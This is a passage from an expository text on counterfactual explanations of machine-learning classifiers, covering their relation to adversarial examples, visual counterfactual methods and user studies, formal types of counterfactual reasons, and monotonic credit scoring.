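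Even when classes are ordered, explaining a prediction in a middle class still requires choosing a foil. "Why not normal weight?" has a clear direction for someone who is overweight, but "why normal weight?" could mean "rather than underweight" or "rather than overweight", and the two answers point in opposite directions. The medium-risk invoice had the same ambiguity.

Ranks can also be a poor measure of how much better one outcome is than another. If the toy lender's applicant wants the cheap loan, a refusal is rated 0 and the expensive loan is rated 0.5, even if she could never keep up the payments on it.

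## Changing a photograph until the label changes: bird species

CEM's search favours a few visible strokes that look like handwriting. Without such preferences, a search for the smallest change that alters a photograph's label usually returns a picture that looks the same as the original. Computer scientists call such pictures adversarial examples and have studied them since 2014, mainly as a weakness of image classifiers. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues proposed their counterfactual search as a way to explain decisions.

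### One search, two uses

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write both searches as the same problem:

min over x′: d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

Here d is again the distance between the original input x and the altered input x′, and y′ is the new class. The formula is the same whether x is a loan application or a photograph.

A toy classifier shows why the answers look so different. Suppose it multiplies the brightness of each pixel, from 0 to 1, by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and outputs "auklet" if the total is positive and "cormorant" if it is negative. A 224 by 224 greyscale photograph has about 50,000 pixels. Changing each one by 0.004, roughly the smallest step a computer screen can show, can move the total by 50,000 × 0.01 × 0.004, or 2. That is enough to switch the label of a photograph with a total of 1.5 from "auklet" to "cormorant"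 without visibly altering it. The toy lender has only two features, so reversing a refusal takes a change in at least one of them that the applicant would notice.

Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons not to worry about the resemblance to adversarial examples. The first was that research on adversarial examples used unsuitable distance measures, which favour tiny changes to many pixels. Browne and Swift reply that changing a single pixel can also produce adversarial examples, citing experiments in which it was usually enough to make a network output at least one other class. The changed pixel is easy to see but does not help explain the classification.

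The second reason was that adversarial pictures don't come from the space of real images and so don't describe possible worlds. Browne and Swift find this reason unsatisfying because people manipulate images all the time, and some adversarial pictures still fool a classifier after someone prints them and photographs the print.

They explain that an applicant understands income and debt, but the redness of one pixel means nothing to anyone. The features a person would use to describe a bird, such as its beak, are spread over many pixels and appear in different places in different photographs. A counterfactual about pixels therefore can't be expressed in terms of a beak, however the search measures distance. A counterfactual about a network's internal features might work better. In an example they admit is contrived, a network would have labelled a picture "car" instead of "building" if a unit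 that responds to hubcaps had been more active. But many units have no clear meaning, and researchers found one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, thinks counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ in kind, because an adversarial example has to be misclassified and a counterfactual does not. He imagines a classifier that always gives the true label. It would have no adversarial examples, but it could still have counterfactuals, such as a picture of a 3 changed just enough to become a real 9. He also rejects the view that the difference depends on whether the features have names, because other researchers have built adversarial examples from tables of named features and apparently meaningful counterfactuals from pixels.

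He also distinguishes counterfactuals from attacks by how much they change the original. An attack can change more than it needs to and still work, but a counterfactual should stay as close to the original as possible, because people will assume every change is part of the reason. If an altered loan application also changes the applicant's gender, she will think her gender mattered, even if the lender's model ignores it.

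Freiesleben's argument shows that "adversarial example" and "counterfactual" don't mean the same thing, but it is less helpful to someone who wants an explanation of a photograph. The auklet with invisible changes is an adversarial example because it is misclassified. If it is also the closest picture with a different label, it meets his definition of a counterfactual. For loans, it can be hard to apply the test of misclassification at all. Browne and Swift point out that a lender's decision settles who gets a loan, whereas a photograph shows an auklet whatever the classifier outputs.

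In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, and derive limits on how far apart their answers can be.

An invisible change may even be an accurate explanation. Freiesleben describes research by Ilyas and colleagues, who argue that adversarial examples exploit patterns that do predict the class, though people don't use them. If so, the search has correctly found what the classifier responds to, but people can't see it. To get a visible change, researchers have to restrict what the search may change, and each restriction adds something that didn't come from the classifier.

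### Borrowing a beak

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) allows only changes copied from another photograph. In its main example, a network has labelled a bird "crested auklet", and the method must explain why the label wasn't "red-faced cormorant", the foil. It starts with the auklet photograph, called the query, and a distractor, which is a photograph the network does label "red-faced cormorant". It then searches for a region in each photograph such that replacing the query's region with the distractor's moves the network's output towards the foil. In this example, it replaces the auklet's beak with the cormorant's.

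The swap takes place inside the network. The first part of the network turns each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each described by 512 numbers, and the second part calculates the class from the grid. The program replaces one cell of the auklet's grid with one cell of the cormorant's, then runs the second part to calculate the new probability of "red-faced cormorant". It tries all 49 × 49, or 2,401, possible swaps and keeps the one that makes this probability highest. If the label hasn't changed, it looks for another swap to add to the first.

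Like CEM, this method needs access to the inside of the network. It also picks swaps greedily and never reconsiders an earlier one, so it may use more swaps than necessary. The picture shown to readers, with one beak pasted over the other, only illustrates the swaps made in the grid.

Goyal and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 200 bird species, using a network that was 79.4 per cent accurate. Changing the label took an average of 7.4 swaps when they chose the foil at random and 5.3 when they chose a similar species. The reader usually sees only the first swap, which often doesn't change the label by itself and so isn't a complete counterfactual.

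The choice of foil species matters much more than the choice of distractor photograph. With different photographs of the same foil species, the best swap was in the same place on the query bird 78 per cent of the time. With different foil species, this fell to 42 per cent. An auklet may differ from a cormorant in its beak and from another bird in its wings, as we would expect from Lipton's account of contrastive questions.

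The method can also help explain mistakes. The network labelled one red-winged blackbird "bronzed cowbird", probably because the red spot on its wing was hard to see. When the researchers asked what change would produce the correct label, the program copied a red spot from another blackbird.

### Teaching people to tell birds apart

Goyal and colleagues then tested whether the highlighted regions could teach people to recognize birds. The participants were 26 graduate students in machine learning. In each session, a student saw nine training photographs of two species and chose a species for each one. After a mistake, some students learned only that they were wrong, some saw a Grad-CAM heatmap of the region that mattered most for the predicted species, and some saw the counterfactual regions in both birds. All the students then classified five new photographs without help. A smaller study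 repeated two of these conditions with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning.

| Feedback after a mistake | Machine learning students | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the answer was wrong | 71.09% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 74.29% | Not tested |
| Counterfactual regions | 78.77% | 72.4% |

The evidence is weak, though the order of the results is encouraging. The students' advantage over the group without explanations reached only an 87 per cent confidence level, below the usual 95 per cent. Their advantage over the heatmap group reached only 51 per cent, which is hardly evidence at all. Goyal and colleagues call for further study. *SCOUT* (2020), which introduces another method of finding such regions, nevertheless describes the counterfactual feedback as much more effective than telling people whether they were right.

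*SCOUT* also improves the experiment. Goyal's students could see the whole of both birds, so they may have learned from parts that the explanation didn't highlight. *SCOUT* prevents this by highlighting only the counterfactual regions.

Even a large improvement would show only that the regions help people distinguish the species, not that people understand the classifier. A correct explanation of the husky classifier would have taught people to look for snow, and they would have done badly on huskies photographed in winter.

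### Swapping like for like

Goyal's method does not require the two regions to show the same part of a bird. In one of the paper's examples, the program replaced a bird's head with another bird's legs. Across all the swaps needed to change the label, the two regions contained the same labelled body part only 20 per cent of the time.

Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, add a preference for matching parts. Their program chooses the swap that maximizes

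log(probability of the foil after the swap) + 0.4 × log(estimated match between the two regions)

The estimate comes from a second network trained on unlabelled photographs. This network tends to represent two beaks similarly, even if they belong to different species. The bird classifier is much worse at this because it is trained to tell one kind of beak from another. The program also searches several photographs of the foil species at once, which gives it more beaks and wings to choose from. To save time, it tests only the best-matching 10% of possible swaps.

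For one type of network, the first swap involved the same body part 39.6 per cent of the time, compared with 17.2 per cent for Goyal's method on the same birds. Over all swaps, the figures were 35.3 and 8.3 per cent. The requirement is therefore only a preference. Most swaps still don't match body parts, though some of these involve regions that contain no labelled part.

With a single distractor photograph, requiring a match raised the average number of swaps from 5.5 to 6.8, because the program sometimes passed over the swap that most affected the classifier's output. Using several photographs reduced the average to 3.9. Vandenhende and colleagues maintain that the explanations remain faithful, since the second network affects only which swap the program chooses and the classifier alone determines the swap's effect. This is true of each swap, but a reader who sees two beaks may conclude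 that the beak mattered most to the classifier, even when swapping parts that don't match would have had a larger effect.

Their teaching experiment involved 25 online workers and covered 155 pairs of species, whereas *SCOUT* had tested only one pair. The workers first looked at ten test photographs without training. They then saw ten pairs of other photographs with everything blurred except the counterfactual regions, and finally classified the same ten test photographs. The researchers ran the experiment once with randomly chosen pairs of photographs and once with pairs on which their method was better than the others at matching body parts.

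| Method | Random pairs | Pairs chosen for better matching |
|---|---|---|
| *SCOUT* | 77.4% | 62.8% |
| Goyal and colleagues | 76.7% | 64.3% |
| Vandenhende and colleagues | 80.5% | 82.1% |

The first column is the fair comparison, and there the new method leads by only three or four points. The second column was designed to exaggerate the differences. Its results suggest that people learn little from seeing a wing next to a head, but they don't suggest that the new method is usually 18 points better. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much any of the methods helped.

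### Pictures made by a second network

Swapping regions can only use parts of existing photographs, and the results often look pasted together. Other methods use a generative model, a network that produces new pictures, to redraw the whole photograph with a small change.

*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduces StylEx, which uses a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator produces pictures and a second network is trained to tell them from real ones, which helps the generator learn to make more realistic pictures. In the type of GAN StylEx uses, a long list of numbers, called style coordinates, controls each picture. Changing one coordinate often changes one recognizable feature, such as the shape of the eyes.

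An ordinary GAN is trained without the classifier, so it may never learn to draw the features the classifier uses. For example, a GAN trained on pictures of retinas might leave out the signs of a disease. StylEx therefore includes the classifier in the training. An encoder converts each photograph into a form from which the generator can redraw it, and the generator also receives the classifier's output for the original. The training penalizes the generator if the classifier's output for the redrawn picture differs from its output for the original, which forces the generator to preserve details that affect the classifier's output.

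A search then finds the important coordinates. To explain how the classifier tells cats from dogs, the program takes many pictures that the classifier doesn't label "dog", raises and lowers each coordinate in each picture, and records how the score for "dog" changes. It keeps the coordinate with the largest average effect, sets aside the pictures for which that change was enough, and repeats the search on the rest. The coordinates it found included ones for open mouths, eye shape, and pointed or dropped ears. People have to work out these descriptions by looking at the pictures.

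For a single photograph, the program can show the effect of each coordinate separately or combine coordinates until the label changes. Because the search averages over many pictures, its results describe the classifier's general behavior better than one of Goyal's swaps does. Dropped ears may raise the score for "dog" on average without raising it for every animal.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures, and can turn pure noise into a realistic picture by removing a little at a time. According to *FiRe* (2026), DiME was the first method to use this process for visual counterfactuals. It adds noise to the photograph, then removes it in steps while adjusting the picture to raise the classifier's score for the foil. Another method, ACE, starts by searching for an adversarial example. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) explains that ACE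 then filters the proposed changes by adding and removing noise, to avoid changes that are invisible.

In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) argue that existing diffusion methods are fragile because they rely on a classifier that works on noisy pictures. They instead build the classifier into the diffusion model, with a layer of concepts that people can interpret. This approach seems better suited to designing a new classifier than to explaining an existing one.

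Mirror-CFE, from Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, starts from the classifier's decision boundary. Just before a typical image network chooses a class, it describes the picture by a list of numbers, and among these descriptions the boundary between two classes is flat. Mirror-CFE treats it as a mirror and moves the description straight towards its reflection on the other side. If m is the original class's lead over the foil, then after a step of size k

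new lead = (1 − 2k) × m

If the original class starts with a lead of 3, its probability against the foil is 0.95. At k = 0.5, the lead is zero and the description lies on the boundary. At k = 0.6, the lead is −0.6 and the foil has a probability of 0.65. At k = 1, the description reaches its reflection and the two probabilities are swapped. A separate network, the decoder, is trained to generate an image for each step, so the user can watch one class turn into the other.

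Chowdhury and colleagues tested Mirror-CFE on digits, clothing, blood cells and faces, but not on birds. To detect adversarial examples, they blurred each altered picture, which should destroy invisible changes, and checked whether the classifier still gave it the new label. Of the digits that Mirror-CFE generated just past the decision boundary, 99 per cent kept the new label after blurring, compared with 79 per cent for the best rival method.

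However, the test seems to miss some cases. Clothing and blood cells also scored 99 per cent just past the boundary, yet Chowdhury and colleagues describe several of their displayed examples, including the blood cell, as adversarial. The changes became easy to see only when they moved the description further towards its reflection, and by then the changes were no longer the smallest that would change the label.

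### The classifier's reasons or the generator's?

Chowdhury and colleagues argue that most methods that use generative models ignore the classifier's own features and decision boundaries, and therefore don't explain how it decides. A defender of these methods could reply that anyone can run the finished picture through the classifier, and if the label changes, the picture is a real counterfactual regardless of how it was made.

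That defence doesn't establish which parts of the picture were necessary. Suppose a classifier distinguishes two species only by the colour of the beak, and the birds with red beaks also have dark wings. A generator that has learned what these birds look like may both redden the beak and darken the wings. The label changes, and the viewer thinks the wings were part of the reason. This is Freiesleben's problem of the applicant whose gender changed along with something else. An invisible change avoids this problem because the generator has added nothing, but the viewer can't see what changed.

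Methods differ in how much they risk this. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* lists three diffusion methods that don't use the classifier's gradient, and reports that they score worse on the usual metrics. StylEx can change one coordinate at a time, which makes it easier to test the beak without changing the wings if the generator has learned separate coordinates for them.

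One example in that paper shows how hard it can be to judge an edit. A classifier's answer changed from "blond" to "not blond" when the program either darkened a person's hair or added a beard. The beard edit exposed a shortcut the classifier should not use if the hair stayed exactly the same, but if the program also darkened the hair a little, the beard may have been irrelevant.

The objection still partly applies to Mirror-CFE. The classifier determines the direction of the change, but the decoder fills in the appearance, and its training rewards pictures that look real. For larger pictures, the classifier's final description contained too little detail and the results were blurry, so the decoder also needed detail from earlier layers of the classifier.

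### Peeky and Stretchy

With real photographs, nobody knows for certain which properties a classifier uses, so it is hard to tell whether viewers have drawn the right conclusion. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* by inventing two animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. One pair of legs is moved inwards on Peeky and outwards on Stretchy. The researchers could also vary the animals' colour, block shape and posture, as well as the background.

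They planted two biases in the training pictures. When the leg position was ambiguous, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue. When the legs were clear, Stretchies tended to have rounder blocks. The researchers then trained a classifier and changed one property at a time to measure its effect. The classifier used leg position most, followed by colour and shape. Changing the background or posture sometimes altered the label too, but in no consistent direction, so they counted both as irrelevant.

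The classifier was an invertible network, which can run backwards to turn its internal description into a picture. To make a counterfactual, the researchers moved the description in the direction that changes the score and ran the network in reverse. They didn't need a second network to generate the picture, so the dispute about generators doesn't apply here.

Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, each with 50 pictures. The counterfactual group saw rows in which one animal gradually changed from Peeky to Stretchy. The concept group saw pictures with highlighted regions matching patterns inside the network. The baseline group saw only ordinary pictures, sorted into five columns from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. Everyone then judged whether each of five properties was relevant to the classifier. Of the 240 people who finished, the researchers kept the 192 whose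 written answers showed they understood the task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its second column shows how often changing the property altered the label.

| Property | Label altered | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 41.7% | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 7.1% | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 3.9% | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
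| Background (irrelevant) | 2.6% | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 3.5–3.6% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than sorted pictures, which need no explanation method. They did help people notice the legs and the colour, and both differences were significant. The concept group did worse than chance. Many expected the highlighting to cover only the legs if the legs mattered, but it usually covered the whole animal, which could equally have pointed to colour, shape or posture.

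Counterfactuals made people worse at judging whether the background was relevant. Its colour changed slightly across each row, by about a tenth as much as the animal's colour. Of the people who commented on this, 29 saw no change and called the background irrelevant. Another 21 saw a change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered. These unwanted changes came from the classifier itself, so removing the separate generator doesn't guarantee that a picture will contain only relevant changes.

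The mistake made by the people who were misled is partly understandable. Changing the background altered the label in 2.6 per cent of cases and changing the shape did so in 3.9 per cent, yet the only correct answer was "irrelevant" for background and "relevant" for shape. The counterfactual group might have done better if the question had let people say how much each property mattered, and in which direction.

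Participants in all three groups also tended to look for rules without exceptions. One person in the baseline group reasoned that colour couldn't be relevant because there were blue Stretchies as well as blue Peekies. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias, because they dismissed colour when its influence was only partial.

### Wing colour or wing pattern

A real bird's properties occur together, unlike Peeky's, which the researchers designed to vary separately. In one of Vandenhende's examples, the swapped regions show two wings that differ in both colour and pattern. The viewer can see where the birds differ, but can't tell whether the classifier responded to the colour, the pattern or the combination. Vandenhende's team had to add another model, which attaches named attributes to the regions, to conclude that it was the pattern.

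To find out from pictures alone whether the wing's new pattern or its new colour changed the label, someone would need a picture of a wing with the new pattern in the old colour, and another with the old pattern in the new colour. There may be no bird with either wing to photograph. A generative model could generate images of them, but a classifier's response to a bird that doesn't exist may not show how it classifies real ones.

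StylEx has the same problem on a smaller scale. Changing one coordinate to open a dog's mouth may also reveal its tongue, so a viewer who describes the change as "open mouth" is guessing that the mouth, rather than the tongue, affected the classifier's output.

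## "Too big to be a cat": what a reason about a whole category requires

"It's too big to be a cat" names one property, size, so the listener doesn't have to guess which part of a picture mattered. It also implies more than any altered photograph can show. Its foil is "cat", so it explains why the animal isn't a cat but leaves open whether it is a dog or a wolf. It implies an upper limit on the size of cats, so it couldn't explain why a mouse isn't one. As a reason about a whole category, it has to hold for every animal above that limit, because if some animals this big were cats, size alone couldn't be the reason this one isn't.

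Size is an awkward feature for a classifier of photographs, because a photograph alone doesn't determine an animal's real size. A kitten near the camera and a tiger far away can cover the same number of pixels. People estimate real size from other things in the picture, such as a doorway, and a network may learn to do something similar. But size is not one of the network's inputs, so a search can't lower it directly, and shrinking the animal in the picture may only make it look further away. An example in which the classifier receives the size directly shows another difficulty.

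### Eight animals

Suppose a classifier uses three features of an animal, each with two values. It labels large, striped animals "tiger" and large, plain ones "dog". It labels small animals "cat" if their ears are pointed and "dog" if their ears are floppy.

| Size and ears | Striped coat | Plain coat |
|---|---|---|
| Large, pointed | Tiger | Dog |
| Large, floppy | Tiger | Dog |
| Small, pointed | Cat | Cat |
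| Small, floppy | Dog | Dog |

"Too big to be a cat" is true of every large animal here, because the top two rows contain no cats. Floppy ears also rule out a cat, whatever the animal's size.

Someone shows the classifier a large, striped animal with pointed ears, gets the answer "tiger" and asks why it isn't a cat. Two changes, equally close to the original, would alter the answer. If the animal were small, the classifier would call it a cat, and if its coat were plain, it would call it a dog. An untargeted search may report only the change of coat, which doesn't explain why the answer wasn't "cat".

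A search aimed at "cat" reports size, but it would give the same answer for a classifier with a different rule. A second classifier could agree with the first on everything except large, plain animals with floppy ears, which it labels "cat". Changing any single feature of the tiger has the same result in both classifiers, so the nearest cat is the same small, striped animal. But "too big to be a cat" is true only of the first classifier, because the second labels some large animals "cat".

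For a large, plain dog with floppy ears, the first classifier's nearest cat differs in both size and ears. A reader might think that the animal isn't a cat because it is both large and floppy-eared, when either feature alone would rule out a cat. If she knows that the search found the smallest change, she can work out that changing only the size or only the ears would not make this animal a cat, but she can't tell whether the same is true of striped animals. An untargeted search would not help, because the smallest change that alters the label is adding stripes, which makes the dog a tiger.

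For a small, plain dog with floppy ears, both kinds of search report that one change, pointed ears, would make it a cat. That doesn't hold for large animals, which are dogs or tigers whatever their ears are like. Floppy ears do rule out a cat at any size, but the answer presents changing them as enough to make the animal a cat, which is true only of small animals.

### Five types of counterfactual

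Amgoud and Cooper's definitions separate these claims. They start from nine properties one might want in an explanation method, such as always returning an answer, and show that these lead to five types of counterfactual. Necessary reasons have the form "if this had not been so, the class would have been different", and sufficient reasons the form "if this had been so, the class would have been different". The table applies the five types to the small, plain dog with floppy ears.

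| Type | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Nothing that lacks these values is a dog | None |
| Sceptical necessary | Changing exactly these values of this animal always changes its class | Floppy ears |
| Global sufficient | Nothing with these values is a dog | Small with pointed ears |
| Sceptical sufficient | Nothing with these values is a dog, and this animal has none of them | Large and striped |
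| Credulous sufficient | Giving this animal these values changes its class | Pointed ears |

The last type is called "credulous" because one successful case is enough. Giving this dog pointed ears changes its class, even though other animals with pointed ears are dogs. Amgoud and Cooper prove that any method that returns the closest input with a different class gives credulous sufficient reasons, whatever distance measure it uses. Nearly all existing methods work this way. The main exception they found is earlier work that produces global necessary reasons, and they describe the other three types as previously unrecognized.

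Global sufficient reasons come closest to the sentence about the cat. If f(x) is the class of the input x, a set of values E is a global sufficient reason against that class when

for every input y that contains E, f(y) ≠ f(x)

"Too big to be a cat" requires two adjustments. The class that E rules out has to be the foil instead of the class the animal received, and E has to consist of values the animal already has:

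E is part of x, and for every input y that contains E, f(y) ≠ foil

Amgoud and Cooper do not define this version, but it is easy to derive from theirs. Their global reasons are the same for every member of a class, so "large" is one answer to what would have stopped any given cat from being classified as a cat. Anyone who then sees that the tiger is large can conclude that it is too big to be a cat. In the second classifier, "large" alone fails the test, but "large and striped" and "large with pointed ears" pass.

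A reason of this kind always exists, because a complete description of the animal fits only one input, and that input isn't a cat. But a complete description is useless as a reason, so it matters whether the classifier also has short ones. In Amgoud and Cooper's example, a program chooses an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity, and always picks the beach when it is hot. They list eight global sufficient reasons against the beach. Two are short (mild weather and freezing weather), and the other six are complete descriptions of a day.

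Naming a foil makes short reasons easier to find. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can guarantee all three of these properties: every explanation is non-empty, every member of a class gets the same explanation, and explanations mention only values that the input has. In the toy classifier, a large, plain dog with pointed ears and a small, striped dog with floppy ears have no features in common, so no shared feature can explain why both are dogs. But each has a single feature that explains why it is not a cat: the first is large, and the second has floppy ears.

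### Checking one animal or all of them

Checking that pointed ears would change the small dog's class takes one run of the classifier with the ears changed. Checking that the classifier never calls a large animal a cat means ruling that out for every combination of the other features. The toy classifier has four such combinations, but a classifier with 30 yes-or-no features, one of them size, has 2²⁹, or about 537 million.

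For classifiers that are known logical formulas with n yes-or-no features, Amgoud and Cooper show that the time needed to check a credulous reason grows only in proportion to n, while checking a global sufficient reason is co-NP-complete. So this difference isn't just due to a poor method. A single large cat would be easy to recognize as an exception, but no known method can quickly confirm, for every formula, that there are no exceptions, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

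Checking that a counterfactual is the closest one is just as hard, because it means ruling out every closer input with a different class. The reader who worked out that the large dog needed both changes was relying on such a claim. Finding a credulous reason can also be hard in the worst case, though the programs compared earlier usually needed only seconds.

These results assume that the person checking has the formula. With a black box, she can only submit queries, and any input she hasn't tried could be an exception. Suppose she submits 300 random large animals and the classifier never answers "cat". If 1 per cent of large animals were cats, the probability of missing them all would be

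0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

She can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the exception rate is below 1 per cent. She would need about 3,000 queries to lower that limit to 0.1 per cent, and would have to test every input to lower it to zero. With 537 million large inputs, a rate just below 1 per cent could still mean more than five million large cats. Rules in Anchors rest on this kind of evidence, so an anchor about size would mean only that large animals are hardly ever cats.

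The limit also depends on how she chooses the animals. If all the exceptions belong to one unusually large breed of cat, random combinations of features may almost never produce one. She could search more efficiently by starting with animals the classifier labels "cat" and making them larger. Finding one exception would refute the general claim, while repeatedly failing to find any would support it without proving it.

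### A rule and a fact

Someone who knows how the classifier works can do better than sampling. Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* assumes that the explainer has a causal model, a set of variables with equations that show how each depends on the others. An answer to "why P rather than Q?" then consists of pairs, each with a value that helped to cause P and the different value that would have helped to cause Q.

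Miller returns to his imaginary classifier of arthropods and asks why it labelled a picture "bee" rather than "fly". The answer has two pairs of values: a stinger instead of no stinger, and four wings instead of two. It leaves out legs and eyes because both insects have six legs and, in his table, five compound eyes. Miller proves that replacing the first value in every pair with the second turns the fact (here, "bee") into the foil ("fly").

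For the large, plain dog with floppy ears, the pairs would be large versus small and floppy versus pointed. The nearest cat provides the same information, which guarantees something only about this dog. In the arthropod example, each difference is also a reason about the whole category, because Miller's classifier is stricter than most practical classifiers. It has only one description for each class and labels anything else "unknown", even a spider with seven legs, so it can't classify anything with four wings as a fly.

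Building on a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, Miller also considers people who don't know how the program works. For them, an explanation can contain a rule about the model as well as facts about the input, and it leaves out whatever they already know. "Too big to be a cat" fits this description. The rule is that the classifier never labels large animals "cat", and the fact is that this animal is large. Someone looking at the animal can see that it is large and needs only the rule. But Miller's definition doesn't provide a way to extract the rule from a black box.

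### When local reasons add up

A complete set of local answers can establish a general reason. This follows from a theorem in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020), which connects two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a set of the input's values that guarantees its class, whatever the other values are. A contrastive explanation is a set of features that can change the class if given suitable new values. Both must be minimal, meaning that if any one feature were removed, the set would no longer guarantee the class or be able to change it, respectively.

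The large, plain dog with floppy ears has two contrastive explanations in the first classifier. Changing the coat makes it a tiger, and changing the size and ears together makes it a cat. By the theorem, an abductive explanation must include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, and no unnecessary features. Here it must include the coat and either the size or the ears. The two abductive explanations are therefore "large and plain" and "floppy-eared and plain", and every animal in the table of eight that matches either description is indeed a dog.

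The theorem also works in the other direction, so the abductive explanations determine the contrastive ones. It holds because a set of fixed values that left out every feature in some contrastive explanation could not guarantee the original class. Those features could all be changed to produce another class while the fixed values stayed the same.

An abductive explanation is a category-level reason, but it answers more than the questioner asked because it explains why the animal is a dog. It includes the coat only because stripes would have made the animal a tiger. To ask about cats alone, we can merge "dog" and "tiger" into a single class, "not a cat". The only minimal change that takes this dog out of the merged class is to change both its size and its ears. Each of those features is therefore a separate reason why the animal is not a cat. It is large, and its ears are floppy.

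The same calculation for the large, striped animal with pointed ears shows exactly what the nearest counterfactual missed about the second classifier.

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal changes that produce a cat | Size | Size; ears and coat together |
| Category-level reasons against "cat" | Large | Large and striped; large with pointed ears |

The classifiers differ only in how they treat the change to the ears and coat. A search for the nearest cat never reports that change, because changing the size alone is a smaller change. A complete list of the minimal changes would show that size alone doesn't rule out a cat, but someone who can only query a black box may not be able to tell when the list is complete.

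Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, merge classes in this way for a medical example. Their classifier assigns patients to disease types 0, 1 and 2. It assigns type 2 to a patient with high blood pressure, a positive CT scan and a normal heart rate. To explain why the answer isn't type 0, they merge the other two types into "not type 0" and calculate every minimal way of leaving that class. There are three:

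- the scan is negative and the heart rate is low;
- the heart rate is low and the blood pressure is low or normal;
- the scan is negative and the blood pressure is normal.

Each of these changes is guaranteed to produce type 0 if the patient's remaining value stays the same. The example ends there, but the changes also determine which of the patient's values rule out type 0. Each change involves two of the three measurements, so no single measurement appears in all of them, but any two measurements include at least one from each change. So this classifier never assigns type 0 to anyone who shares two of this patient's three results, whatever the third result is. For example, high blood pressure and a positive scan are enough to rule it out. This is the same kind of reason as "too big to be a cat", except that it uses two features.

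The method needs access to the model itself. Zhang and Darwiche use Bayesian networks, which calculate the probability of each class from a diagram of how the variables depend on one another. They translate these networks into logical formulas. They tested the translation on 554 problems with between 13 and 30 features, allowing four hours for each. Their program completed 492, compared with 166 for an earlier one. On one problem with 22 yes-or-no features, or about 4.2 million possible inputs, it took 30 seconds instead of nearly seven hours. So it can be practical to check general claims about models of this size. But each test problem had only two classes and at most 30 features, while a photograph has thousands of pixels.

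A less ambitious approach is to state the conditions under which a counterfactual works. The formal search that did well in the comparison of counterfactual methods produces what Ignatiev and colleagues call conjunctive counterfactuals, which specify which features to change, which to keep and which don't matter. For the small, plain dog with floppy ears, the answer would be to change the ears to pointed and keep the size small, whatever the coat is like. The simpler counterfactual, "pointed ears would make it a cat", leaves out the condition about size.

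To find these conditions, the program first looks for a minimal change that produces the new class. It then computes an abductive explanation of the altered input, making sure the explanation includes the changed features. Any other features in that explanation are the ones to keep. Like the method for the disease types, the program needs access to the model itself, not just its outputs.

The guarantee often covers few inputs. For tree ensembles, an average of 8.2 features had to stay the same, and 58 per cent of all features were free to vary. For neural networks, 20.6 had to stay the same and only 17 per cent were free. Choosing altered inputs further from the decision boundary raised the share of free features to 22 per cent, but 12 per cent of the explanations for networks still covered only a single input.

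Even a broad conjunctive counterfactual wouldn't justify "too big to be a cat", which means that an animal's size rules it out of the foil class. The counterfactual only guarantees that small animals with pointed ears are cats, so large animals could be cats as well.

### Why credit is easier

Most of these problems don't arise when explaining a refused loan. There is usually only one foil, and the lender's features are named quantities. Many credit scores, like those from Equifax's constrained network, are also monotonic, so a higher income never lowers them.

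If a classifier is monotonic, one query can settle a claim about a whole category. The toy lender's score is 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt − 1.0. To find out whether an income of 19 rules out a loan, someone can submit an imaginary applicant who earns 19 and has the best possible value for every other feature, which here means no debt. The score is 0.05 × 19 − 1.0 = −0.05, so the lender refuses. Since nobody who earns 19 or less can score higher, the lender refuses all of them.

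With 30 features, she would set the other 29 to their best values and still need only one query, whereas the animal classifier could require hundreds of millions of queries. Amgoud and Cooper also note that some explanation problems that are hard in general can be solved efficiently for monotonic functions. For animals, one query would be enough only if someone knew which ears and coat make a cat most likely at every size.

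We can also learn more from an ordinary counterfactual when the lender is monotonic. The applicant who earns 40 and owes 15 would have needed an income of 50, so the lender refuses everyone who earns less than 50 and owes at least 15. Her income is too low for her debt, and the same reason applies to all of them. The size of the shortfall varies, though. She is 10 short, but someone who earns 40 and owes 25 is 30 short.

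Not every monotonic lender has a reason based on income alone. The toy lender in the first section had none because it put no upper limit on the points for a bank balance, so there was no best possible balance to use in the query.

The argument fails completely if the score changes direction, as it does for the lender that prefers two to four years of employment. Suppose another lender offers a subsidized loan only to people who earn between 50 and 60. It refuses an applicant who earns 70, but we can't infer from that refusal whether it would refuse someone who earns less.

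An outsider can't prove by sampling that a black box is monotonic, just as she can't prove that it never labels a large animal "cat". The score could dip between two incomes she tested. If the lender builds monotonicity into its model, it can assure her that the score never dips, and she can then treat her counterfactual as evidence about other applicants. Otherwise, she can rely on the counterfactual only for her own application.

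### What local explanations promised

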